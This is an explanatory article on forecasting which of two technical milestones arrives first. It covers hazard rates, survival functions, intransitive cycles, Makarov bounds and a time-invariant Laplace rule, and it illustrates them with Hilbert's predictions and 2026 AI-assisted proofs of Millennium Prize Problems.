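# Which of two technical milestones comes first, and what the gap between them shows

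## What does it mean to ask which of two milestones will come first?

An order forecast is an estimate of the probability that one technical milestone will arrive before another. A forecaster might estimate how likely mathematicians are to prove one conjecture before a second, or how likely engineers are to build a profitable fusion plant before they find a cheap way to store solar energy from summer until winter. Historians and commentators look at past achievements instead, and treat the time between two of them as a measure of how hard the later one was, or of who was ahead. Both kinds of judgment depend on how people define the achievements, what speeds them up or delays them, and whose achievements they compare.

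David Hilbert, the German mathematician whose 1900 list of 23 open problems shaped much of the century's research, made a well-known set of predictions in a lecture on number theory at Göttingen in 1919 or 1920. He gave three examples of problems that look simple but are extremely hard. Cosgrave, in *Hilbert's seventh problem*, quotes the account in Constance Reid's biography of Hilbert. The first example was the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where the zeta function takes the value zero, and through that about how the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had recently made much progress on it, and Hilbert hoped to see a proof himself. The second was Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It was very old and seemed to need entirely new methods, so Hilbert thought perhaps the youngest people in the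 room would live to see it solved. The third was to prove that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert believed that it was, but said nobody present would live to see a proof.

| Problem | When Hilbert expected a proof | When the proof came |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | In his own lifetime (he died in 1943) | 2026 |
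| Fermat's Last Theorem | Perhaps in the lifetime of his youngest listeners | 1994 |
| Transcendence of 2 to the power √2 | In the lifetime of nobody present | About 1930 |

The proofs came in the reverse of the order Hilbert's remarks imply. In 1929 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Gelfond proved a closely related result. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who had heard Hilbert's lecture as a student, soon extended Gelfond's method to 2 to the power √2 but declined to publish, and another Russian, Kuzmin, published a proof in 1930. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, when a listener aged 20 at the time of the lecture would have been about 94. The Riemann hypothesis remained open until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered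 mathematics’ greatest challenge* recounts.

The story rests on Siegel's memory of a lecture, which Reid published half a century later, and people repeat it because the predictions went so wrong, so it doesn't show how well experts forecast in general. Hilbert also gave only rough dates for the three problems, and the order is inferred from them. A forecaster can get the order right even when the dates are wrong. If the Riemann proof had come in 1950, Fermat's in 2030 and the third in 2100, Hilbert would have missed two of his three dates but ranked the problems correctly.

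### The basic terms

A milestone is an achievement defined precisely enough that people can agree on the date when someone reached it. That agreement usually needs a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance that says what evidence counts and who decides. Different criteria for solving the Riemann hypothesis give different dates. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations behind Lean and its shared mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, has a slower test. IBTimes Australia's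 *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. If the criterion is that the institute awards the prize, the milestone cannot be reached before late 2028.

Some famous goals are not milestones because nobody can ever date their completion. Hilbert's 23rd problem called for further development of the calculus of variations, and the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's Problems* notes that his wording gives no clear endpoint. Other goals can be given a date that later proves wrong. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published what mathematicians took for a solution of the 21st problem. Much later Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample, so anyone who had drawn a conclusion from the 1908 date had to withdraw it.

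The arrival time of a milestone is the date on which someone reaches it. Until then the date is uncertain, so a forecaster describes it with a probability distribution, such as a 10 percent chance of a proof before 2030, 40 percent between 2030 and 2050, and the rest later or never. Some milestones are never reached. For example, Gödel in 1940 and Cohen in 1963 together showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, the subject of Hilbert's first problem. A forecaster in 1930 might have expected a proof from those axioms, but none was possible, although the question itself did get an answer.

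The survival function gives the same information in another form. For each future date, it gives the probability that nobody has reached the milestone by then. In the example just given, it is 90 percent in 2030 and 50 percent in 2050. It never rises, and if the milestone may be impossible, it levels off above zero.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that someone reaches the milestone, given that nobody has yet. If an open conjecture has a constant 2 percent chance of being settled each year, it has about an 82 percent chance of still being open after ten years. Hazard rates seldom stay constant for that long. In June 2026, the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unresolved. After 167 years of failed attempts, a rate of around 1 percent a year would have seemed reasonable. By October, AI systems were settling one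 old problem after another, so that history had become a poor guide to the next twelve months.

Two milestones are independent when learning the date of one does not change the forecast for the other. For example, astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930, about when Kuzmin published his proof, but the timing was a coincidence, and the discovery gave nobody a reason to expect the proof sooner.

A common cause is a factor, such as money or better tools, that moves the dates of both milestones. For example, on 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved another of the Millennium Prize Problems, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and it had been open for roughly 90 years,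 according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis followed 73 days later. The mathematics of fluids and of prime numbers have little in common, and the proofs came from different companies. But the Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September, and it is hard to believe that two such old problems were solved in the same season for unconnected reasons. When two milestones share a cause, news of one is evidence about the other. A conditional forecast puts a number on this connection by forecasting one event on the assumption that another happens, or happens by a given date.

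If reaching one milestone logically implies reaching another, the two are linked more tightly than any common cause could link them. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of the full hypothesis would also have proved the weaker one. The weaker one could therefore be proved earlier or at the same time, but never later. OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, 45 days before Alpöge's release.

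### Order, gap and lag

Order, gap and lag are easy to confuse. The order is which of two milestones comes first, and the gap is the time between them. The lag is the time between a leader and a follower reaching the same milestone.

By date of announcement, Navier–Stokes came before Riemann, with a gap of 73 days. The order and the gap can differ greatly in how predictable they are. In 1950, anyone who understood the Riemann hypothesis and its weaker version could have been certain that the full hypothesis would not be proved before the weaker one. That would not have helped them predict the gap, which could have been zero, a century, or endless.

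A lag is the time between two parties reaching the same milestone. One example is the solution of Hilbert's seventh problem, the general question of which 2 to the power √2 is a single case. Gelfond and Theodor Schneider, a doctoral student of Siegel's, solved it independently in 1934. Cosgrave dates Gelfond's publication to 1 April, with a question mark, and Schneider's submission to 28 May. He also puts the interval at under six weeks, which does not fit those dates, so the lag was between one month and two.

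The most damaging mistake is to confuse a gap with a lag. OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes result in September, and an Anthropic mathematician announced one on the Riemann hypothesis 73 days later, in November. Because the companies reached different milestones, this gap doesn't show that Anthropic was 73 days behind, or that it had pulled ahead by solving the more famous problem. To measure a lag, we would need to know when Anthropic's model could first have solved Navier–Stokes, or when OpenAI's could first have solved the Riemann hypothesis.

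### How the question can come out

With a deadline, the question "Which comes first, A or B?" has at least three possible answers: A first, B first, or neither in time. The last is often the most likely, and people tend to leave it out. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set its model to work on all six Millennium problems then open, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. If someone had asked him that day whether the attempt would solve Riemann or Navier–Stokes first, the honest answer would have been that it would probably solve neither.

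Leaving out "neither" as an answer distorts the other two. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to A coming first by 2035, 10 percent to B coming first, and 75 percent to neither being reached by then. A is the favourite, but it probably won't come first by 2035. A headline that reports only "60 percent for A" gives A's share of the cases in which at least one milestone is reached, and omits the 75 percent chance that neither is.

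Two milestones can also tie. Alpöge's release claimed both the Riemann hypothesis and the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis, so the two tie by date of announcement. But IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes clear that the certificate of 21 November covers only the original hypothesis, so the original came first by date of certification.

Changing the definition of a milestone can also reverse the order. Hilbert's 13th problem asks whether the solutions of certain seventh-degree equations can be built up from functions of only two variables. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in 1957 that they can, if the functions need only be continuous. Hilbert's 10th problem asks for a method that would determine, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed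 the proof that no such method exists. By these definitions, the 13th problem was solved 13 years before the 10th. But under stricter conditions on the functions, the 13th was still open when the Simons Foundation drew up its list, so the 10th came first.

The same thing has happened with the proofs of 2026. Navier–Stokes was announced before Riemann. OpenAI published a Lean check with its Navier–Stokes proof, but Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported in November that mathematicians thought the proof was correct but had not fully vetted it. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which summarises a BBC report, says there is more confidence in the Riemann proof. A forecaster whose criterion was "outside experts confirm the proof" could reasonably score Riemann as first. Without a resolution criterion,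 people can dispute whose forecast of the order was right, and they probably will when the gap is as short as 73 days.

### Why people ask

The most common reason to ask which of two milestones will come first is planning. Many published theorems have been proved only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and for decades a number theorist could choose to spend several years trying to prove one of them without that assumption. Whether the effort was worthwhile depended on whether the work would be finished before someone proved the hypothesis and made it largely unnecessary. The date of a proof of the hypothesis mattered to this decision only in relation to the date the work would be finished.

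The question is more pressing when one thing has to be ready before another arrives. A proof of 17 million lines is far too long for any person to read, and mathematicians could confirm it within a day only because a tool for checking it already existed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Microsoft had developed that tool, Lean, in the early 2010s, first of all to verify software. The prize rules were not ready. The Clay Institute had no settled policy on AI-assisted solutions when one arrived, and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes its president, Martin Bridson, telling the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". For people with something to prepare, the order can matter more than either date, since a checking tool that arrives ten years late does no harm if the proof is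 eleven years late.

Others ask in order to judge difficulty. With his three predictions, Hilbert was essentially ranking the problems by how hard they were. The order in which problems are actually solved is a reliable guide to their difficulty only if people work equally hard on each and have the same tools, which was not the case between 1930 and 2026.

People also ask in order to judge who leads. In 2026 the answer depended on the milestone. OpenAI was first to announce a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, but it acknowledges that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were first on the related Euler equations. By then the two had worked on such problems for nearly a year. The Pioneer also reports that OpenAI began its attempt only after rumours had spread that two Millennium problems had been solved. The date of an announcement shows who finished first, but not how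 long each side had been working or what it knew of the other.

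## How is the probability of an order calculated?

A forecaster who has a probability distribution for each of two independent milestones can calculate an order forecast from them. Milestone A comes first if it arrives on some date and B has still not arrived by then. So the forecaster takes the possible dates one at a time, multiplies the chance that A arrives on that date by the chance that B arrives later, and adds up the products:

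P(A first) = sum over all dates t of P(A arrives at t) × P(B arrives after t)

The second factor is B's survival function. Multiplying the two is legitimate only if the milestones are independent.

Take the race between a profitable fusion plant and a cheap way to store solar energy from summer until winter, with invented probabilities.

| Period | Fusion arrives | Storage arrives |
|---|---|---|
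| 2030s | 30% | 20% |
| 2040s | 40% | 30% |
| Later or never | 30% | 50% |

Fusion arrives in the 2030s and storage later with probability 30% × 80%, or 24 percent. Fusion arrives in the 2040s and storage after that decade with probability 40% × 50%, or 20 percent. Fusion therefore arrives in an earlier decade than storage with probability 44 percent. The same calculation for storage gives 14 + 9 = 23 percent, and the chance that neither arrives before 2050 is 30% × 50%, or 15 percent. In the remaining 18 percent of cases, both arrive in the same decade, and the order is unknown. Splitting those cases evenly gives 53 percent for fusion, 32 percent for storage and 15 percent for neither. Shorter periods are a better solution. If the forecaster spreads each decade's probability evenly over its ten years, the chance of a tie falls from 18 percent to about 2 percent.

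As the periods get shorter still, the sum becomes an integral over all dates of the probability density of A's date multiplied by B's survival function. Medical statisticians use the same integral to compare treatments. In *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026) apply it to patients in two arms of a trial. The milestone is a stroke or a death, and the patient who reaches it later wins. Their formula gives the chance that A is later, so a forecaster subtracts it from one to get the chance that A comes first.

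### Two constant rates

The integral has a simple answer when both hazard rates are constant. Call them a and b. The chance that A is still outstanding at time t is e^(−at), and for B it is e^(−bt). The density of A's arrival at t is a × e^(−at), so

P(A first) = ∫ a e^(−at) × e^(−bt) dt = a/(a + b)

with the integral running from now to infinity. There is also a way to see this without calculus. While both milestones are outstanding, the chance that A arrives in the next short interval stands to the chance that B does as a stands to b. That ratio is the same in every interval, so it is also the ratio at the moment when one of them finally arrives.

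If time is treated as continuous, with rates of 10 percent a year for A and 5 percent for B, A comes first with probability 10/15, or two thirds. A forecaster who works in whole years, giving A a 10 percent chance each year and B a 5 percent chance, gets 65.5 percent for A first, 31 percent for B first and 3.4 percent for a tie.

Only the ratio of the rates affects this result. Rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent would also make A first with probability two thirds, although the average wait would be ten times as long. If there is a deadline, the size of the rates matters too. The chance that neither milestone arrives within D years is e^(−(a+b)D), and the remaining probability is split between A coming first and B coming first in the ratio a to b.

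| Deadline | A first | B first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| 5 years | 35% | 18% | 47% |
| 10 years | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| 20 years | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| None | 67% | 33% | 0% |

In every row of the table, A is twice as likely as B to come first, but the probability that A comes first by the deadline stays below 50% until the deadline is a little over nine years away. If both rates were a tenth as high, the probabilities for ten years would be the ones the table gives for one year.

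Hazard rates are seldom constant, but the result still holds if they rise and fall in proportion. Suppose a funding boom doubles both rates for five years and a slump then halves them. A's rate is always twice B's, so A still has a two-thirds chance of coming first if at least one milestone must eventually arrive. Statisticians call this condition proportional hazards. Under it, Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes give the chance that A comes second as 1/(1 + HR), where HR, the hazard ratio, is A's rate divided by B's. With a ratio of 2 that chance is one third, which agrees with the constant-rate answer. A forecaster may find the ratio easier to judge than either rate, since estimating a rate from past progress has its own problems.

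### Why the earlier median can lose

People often compare two forecasts by their medians, the dates by which each milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The milestone with the earlier median looks like the favourite, but it may not be. In the following case the two dates are independent:

| Milestone | Earlier date | Later date | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 (51%) | 2060 (49%) | 2030 |
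| B | 2029 (40%) | 2040 (60%) | 2040 |

A's median is ten years earlier than B's, but A comes first only if it arrives in 2030 and B arrives in 2040, which has probability 51% × 60%, or about 31 percent. B comes first the other 69 percent of the time, either because it arrives in 2029 or because it arrives in 2040 and A doesn't arrive until 2060.

A median divides the probability in half but doesn't show how each half is spread. Moving A's later date from 2060 to 2035 would leave its median at 2030 but raise its chance of being first from 31 to 60 percent. Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they compare survival times. McCaw, Kim and Wei (2022), in *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials*, point out that a difference in medians reflects only the centres of two distributions and misses both early and late differences, while the hazard ratio gives more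 weight to late ones. Reporting both can lead to incoherent conclusions.

Comparing medians is safe in some cases. If the dates are independent and each distribution is symmetric about its median, the difference between the dates is also symmetric, so the milestone with the earlier median is more likely to come first. Comparing medians also works for two constant hazard rates, because the milestone with the higher rate is more likely to come first and always has the earlier median. But a milestone that may never arrive cannot have a symmetric distribution, since some of its probability lies beyond every date. Forecasts with a long tail of late dates are not symmetric either, and technical forecasts often have one.

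### Three milestones can run in a circle

With three milestones, even correct pairwise forecasts can look contradictory. Let each of the following be equally likely to arrive in any of its three years, independently of the others:

- A: year 2, 4 or 9
- B: year 1, 6 or 8
- C: year 3, 5 or 7

Each pair has nine equally likely combinations of dates. A comes before all three of C's dates if it arrives in year 2, two of them if it arrives in year 4, and none if it arrives in year 9, so A comes before C in five of the nine combinations. The same method also gives five of nine for C before B and for B before A. A therefore probably comes before C, C before B, and B before A. The average date is year 5 for all three, so comparing averages would not reveal this cycle.

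This is the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2013) traces it to a 1959 note by the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła. It became famous in 1970, when Martin Gardner wrote in his *Mathematical Games* column about dice with the same property. The best-known set, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented, has four dice, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3.

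The more likely orders of each pair can form a cycle even when one date is certain. In an example that Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes take from Trybuła's work, C is certain to arrive in year 3. A arrives in year 2 with probability 60 percent and otherwise in year 5, and B arrives in year 1 with probability 30 percent and otherwise in year 4. The probability is 60 percent that A comes before C, 70 percent that C comes before B, and 58 percent that B comes before A.

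In every possible outcome, the three milestones arrive in a definite order. The circle appears only when a forecaster reduces the outcomes to one comparison for each pair. A forecaster who wants to know which of the three will come first should calculate each one's probability of coming first directly, because the pairwise favourites don't determine those probabilities. In the example with nine different years, A and B each come first with probability 10/27, or 37 percent, and C with probability 7/27, or 26 percent.

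A circle of independent milestones must include at least one fairly weak favourite. With three milestones and no ties, at least one pairwise probability in the circle must be 61.8 percent or lower. Longer circles allow stronger favourites, but any finite circle must include a probability below 75 percent. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes also give a quick check, which goes back to Trybuła. If the chance that A precedes B, multiplied by the chance that B precedes C, is at least one half, then A is at least as likely as not to precede C. With 75 and 70 percent, the product is 52.5 percent, which is enough. With 65 and 65 percent, it is about 42 percent, and the forecaster has to compare A with C directly. One overwhelming favourite does not rule out a circle, because a single probability in a circle can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent. Circles are impossible if all the distributions are symmetric,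 if they have the same shape and differ only by a shift in time, or if every pair has proportional hazards.

When two milestones can arrive in the same year, A may be more likely to precede B than to follow it and still have less than an even chance of preceding it. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) illustrates this distinction with counts of cubes in geometric patterns, arranged in cycles where A beats B more often than it loses, as B does against C and C against A. In three dimensions, the winning probabilities are 27/64, 28/64 and 29/64, all below one half because draws are common. In four dimensions, they are 132/256, 131/256 and 129/256, all above one half, which meets the stricter condition of the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. A forecaster who writes "probably before" should mean a probability above one half.

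### When the dates are linked

All of these sums assume that the two dates are independent, but for many pairs of milestones they aren't. Better AI systems, for example, probably contributed to both the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026. When two dates are dependent, their separate distributions are not enough to determine which is likely to come first.

The probability that A comes before B depends on how their dates are related, as well as on the distribution of each date, as an extreme example shows. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to arrive in any year from 1 to 10. If they are independent, each is first with probability 45 percent, and they tie with probability 10 percent. If instead B always arrives one year after A, except that B arrives in year 1 when A arrives in year 10, B is still equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years, but A is first 90 percent of the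 time. If the roles of A and B are swapped, A is first only 10 percent of the time.

The correlation coefficient is about 0.45 under both links, so it would not reveal the difference. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, can leave neither milestone more likely to come first. If the dates always coincide, the milestones always tie. If the two years always add up to 11, so that one is late exactly when the other is early, each milestone comes first half the time.

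From the two separate distributions alone, a forecaster can calculate only a range for the probability that one milestone comes first. Andrey Kolmogorov asked how much the distribution of a sum can vary when only the distributions of its two parts are fixed. Makarov and Rüschendorf independently found the limits in the early 1980s. Forecasters can apply these limits, called Makarov bounds, to the difference between two dates.

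The lower bound is easy to understand. Pick any date. If A has a 75 percent chance of having arrived by then and B has only a 50 percent chance, then in at least 25 percent of cases A has arrived and B has not, however the two are linked. The forecaster looks for the date at which A's lead of this kind is largest, and that lead is the smallest possible probability that A is first. The upper bound comes from the same search with the roles reversed. The largest lead that B has at any date is probability that A cannot claim. (When ties are possible, this second search compares the chance that B has arrived by the end of a year with the chance that A arrived before that year began, so that a tie does not count as a win for A.)

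Economists use these bounds for a problem with the same structure. Fan and Park (2009), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, consider a trial in which some people receive a treatment and others do not. The trial shows how outcomes are distributed in each group, but not how any one person would have fared both with and without the treatment, so the link between the two outcomes is unknown. Their formula limits the share of people whose gain is below any given amount. If the two outcomes are replaced by the dates of A and B, the same formula limits the probability that A's date minus B's is below zero, meaning that A comes first.

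| Separate forecasts | A first if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates of 10% (A) and 5% (B) a year | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| Bell curves centred on 2035 (A) and 2040 (B), each with a standard deviation of 5 years | 76% | 38% | 100% |
| A in 2030 or 2060, B in 2029 or 2040, as above | 31% | 11% | 51% |
| Both equally likely in years 1 to 10 | 45% | 0% | 90% |

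The bell-curve row uses a formula that *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets* (Fan and Park, 2009) derives for two normal distributions of equal width. The ranges are wide, and all four include 50 percent, so the separate forecasts alone do not establish which milestone is more likely to come first. In the third row, A could even become the slight favourite if B always arrived in 2040 whenever A arrived in 2030.

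Zhang and Richardson (2024) found in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* that the lower bound in Fan and Park's formula, which is sound for continuous outcomes, is too low when outcomes come in steps, such as whole years. In the ten-year example, the formula puts the minimum chance that A arrives no later than B at zero. The corrected minimum is 10 percent, because A has a 10 percent chance of arriving in year 1 and B cannot arrive before then. The correction matters less as the steps get finer. With 120 equally likely months instead of ten years, the corrected minimum falls below 1 percent.

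The bounds allow for every possible link, including absurd ones such as the ten-year cycle, but a forecaster usually knows enough to rule most of them out. For example, if B logically requires A, A cannot come second. If the link is looser, it helps to describe how it works.

Shared funding is one common reason the dates of two milestones are linked. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the rates for A and B are 20 and 10 percent in the boom and 5 and 2.5 percent in the slump. Early news of A would then be evidence of a boom and would make an early B more likely. Yet the probability that A comes first is two thirds in both scenarios, and therefore two thirds overall. A forecaster who averaged the scenarios into one distribution for each milestone, and then treated the dates as independent, would get 64 percent. This error of about 3 percentage points comes from ignoring the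 link between the dates, and it grows with the contrast between boom and slump. If the boom rates were 16 times the slump rates, instead of four times, the error would be about 6 points.

A single breakthrough might instead deliver both milestones at once, just as a new proof method could settle two conjectures. If the overall rates stay at 10 and 5 percent a year, but 3 percentage points of each come from a shared breakthrough, that leaves 7 points for A alone and 2 for B alone. The three possible events then have rates of 7, 2 and 3, so A is first with probability 7/12 (58 percent), B is first with probability 2/12 (17 percent), and they arrive together with probability 3/12 (25 percent). The chance that A is first has fallen from 67 to 58 percent, but its odds against B, leaving ties aside, have risen from 2:1 to 3.5:1. Whether the link helps or hurts A depends on how ties are counted.

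### Why subtracting medians does not give the median gap

When forecasters publish a median date for each milestone, subtracting one from the other may not give the median gap. In the two-date example, the medians are 2030 for A and 2040 for B, which suggests that B will arrive about ten years after A. But the possible gaps, counted from A to B, are −31, −20, −1 and +10 years, with probabilities of about 20, 29, 20 and 31 percent. The median gap is therefore −1 year, meaning that B arrives a year before A.

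Unlike the median gap, the average gap always equals the difference between the two average dates, however the dates are related, as long as both averages exist. An average does not exist if its milestone might never arrive, which is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

With constant rates of 10 percent a year for A and 5 percent for B, the median dates are 6.9 and 13.9 years away, a difference of 6.9 years. If the dates are independent, the median gap is 5.8 years, counting the gap as negative when B comes first. The median gap regardless of order is 10.9 years.

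The difference between medians would be right if B always took exactly twice as long as A. The two milestones would then always fall at the same percentile of their respective distributions, which statisticians call perfect positive dependence. Fan and Park show that subtracting matching percentiles gives all the percentiles of the gap only under this dependence, and only if the difference grows from lower percentiles to higher ones. The median alone can also be right in other cases, such as when the dates are independent and both distributions are symmetric.

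If we don't know how the two dates are linked, the median gap is as uncertain as the order. For the same two constant rates, Fan and Park's bounds for percentiles allow a median gap anywhere from B arriving 6.9 years before A to B arriving 13.9 years after it. Published medians for two milestones therefore don't determine the median gap unless the forecaster also reports how the dates are linked.

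### A procedure

1. Write a resolution criterion for each milestone. Set a deadline, and decide how to count a tie.
2. Give each milestone a probability for every year up to the deadline, and one for "later or never". Use months if the race is likely to be close.
3. Ask whether news of A's date would change the forecast for B. If it would not, apply the sum over dates directly. If it would, describe two or three scenarios within which the dates are roughly independent, apply the sum in each, and average the results by the scenarios' probabilities.
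4. Report the chances of A first, B first, a tie and neither, and check that they add up to 100 percent. With three or more milestones, calculate the chance that each is first of all.
5. Find the Makarov bounds from the separate distributions. If 50 percent lies between them, state the assumption about the link that makes one milestone the favourite.
6. To forecast the gap, draw a scenario at random and then a date for each milestone within it, and record the difference. After several thousand draws, read the median from the recorded differences, and count separately the draws in which a milestone never arrives.

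## How does past progress help to date two future milestones?

To calculate an order forecast, a forecaster needs a probability for every possible date of each milestone, and has to base most of these probabilities on past evidence. The amount of evidence varies widely. For an unproved conjecture, the only evidence may be the number of years mathematicians have worked on it without success. For a technology such as solar panels, there may be decades of prices, which show how far off the goal is and how fast it is getting closer.

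### A forecast from waiting time alone

Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional tool for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If an experiment has succeeded S times in N trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2). With no successes this is 1/(N + 2), so repeated failure lowers the chance but never brings it to zero.

When people wait for something to happen, nothing marks where one trial ends and the next begins, and dividing the same period differently changes the estimated probability. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show this with an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the whole decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3, or 67 percent. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, which comes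 to 11/21, or 52 percent.

Their solution is to make the trials shorter and shorter. Divide T years without success into N equal trials. The next t years then contain N × t/T trials of the same length, and most of the terms in the product cancel:

P(no success in the next t years) = (N + 1)/(N + 1 + N × t/T)

As N grows, this approaches

P(no success in the next t years) = 1/(1 + t/T)

For the earthquakes that gives 50 percent, whatever unit of time the forecaster prefers.

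Sevilla and Erdil derive the same formula in a way that makes its assumptions clearer. They assume the milestone has a constant but unknown hazard rate. The forecaster starts from a prior (a distribution of belief before seeing the evidence) that is the same whether time is measured in years or months, then updates it on the T years of failure. With no successes, this prior doesn't yield a usable answer, so they add one "virtual success". The unknown rate then has an average of 1/T, and averaging over its possible values gives 1/(1 + t/T).

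The formula is a survival function, which gives the probability that a goal will still be open after t more years. A goal that has been open for T years has an even chance of staying open for at least another T. Its hazard rate, the chance per year of reaching the goal if it is still open, is 1/(T + t). This rate falls as t grows because each further year of failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

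Now take two independent goals, A open for a years and B open for b years, with A the newer. Putting these survival functions into the general formula for an order gives

P(A first) = ∫ a/(a + t)² × b/(b + t) dt

with the integral running from now to infinity. Only the ratio of the two waiting times matters. If r = b/a, splitting the fraction into simpler ones and integrating each gives

P(A first) = r(r − 1 − ln r)/(r − 1)²

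| B has been open | Chance that A, the newer goal, comes first |
|---|---|
| As long as A | 50% |
| Twice as long | 61% |
| 3 times as long | 68% |
| 5 times as long | 75% |
| 10 times as long | 83% |
| 100 times as long | 96% |

In the summer of 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, since 1859, and P versus NP for 55 years, since 1971. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can check quickly. The ratio of the two ages is 3.04, which gives a 68 percent chance that P versus NP would be settled first.

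A forecaster who held the two current rates constant, at 1/55 and 1/167 a year, would get 75 percent. The rule gives less because the rates get closer together the longer the wait lasts. After another century without success, they would be 1/155 and 1/267.

Under the rule, P versus NP had a 15 percent chance of being settled within ten years, and the Riemann hypothesis had a 6 percent chance. The chance that both would still be open in 2036 was 80 percent.

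The Riemann hypothesis was settled first, in November 2026. The forecast had given that order a 32 percent chance, so the order doesn't count heavily against it, although the same rule gave the hypothesis only a 0.6 percent chance of being settled within a year.

### What the record of old conjectures suggests

The rule uses no information about mathematics, so it would give the same answer for two earthquakes or two lost manuscripts. An obvious check is to see how long conjectures have stayed open.

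*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports such a check by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020. It then estimated the share still open at each age with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to analyze survival times. An open conjecture counts as unsolved up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation, so the group could include it without guessing when it would be solved.

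A single exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely, which implies a constant hazard rate of about 0.6 percent a year. If the curve applies to each conjecture, a problem open for 167 years is as likely to be solved next year as one open for 55, and the chance that P versus NP is solved first is 50 percent.

| | Time-invariant Laplace rule | Half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|
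| Riemann hypothesis settled within ten years | 6% | 6% |
| P versus NP settled within ten years | 15% | 6% |
| P versus NP settled first | 68% | 50% |

The two methods happen to give nearly identical estimates for the Riemann hypothesis. They differ only on P versus NP, because only one of them counts a wait of just 55 years as a reason to expect an earlier solution.

It would be such a reason if conjectures differed a lot in difficulty. The easy ones would be solved early and leave the hard ones, so the survival curve for the whole collection would drop steeply at first and flatten later. Bergal's curve does neither, perhaps because conjectures differ less in difficulty than one would think, or because the number of mathematicians has grown fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining ones.

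The way the list was made could also have straightened the curve. Bergal points out that especially hard conjectures may be more notable. A conjecture proved within two years usually has no time to become famous as a conjecture, so the list is missing quick proofs that would have made the early part of the curve steeper. Bergal also suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved. If so, the list is also missing many of the conjectures that stayed open longest, which would have made the later part flatter. The last century of the curve has few data points in any case.

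The missing quick successes hardly affect the comparison between Riemann and P versus NP, since neither problem was solved quickly. The missing old failures matter more because they make the rate for very old problems look too high. The true chance that P versus NP would be solved first was therefore probably above 50 percent, and a forecast of around 60 percent would have been defensible.

A better test is already running. Sempere, in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, listed 206 conjectures that were still open in about November 2022, with the year each was posed, and calculated how many should fall if Laplace's rule is right. Because the list was fixed in advance, nobody's memory can favour the solved ones. Applying the 117-year half-life to the same 206 conjectures gives much lower numbers:

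| Period | Solved, by Laplace's rule (90% interval) | Solved, with a half-life of 117 years (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 | 4 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 | 6 |
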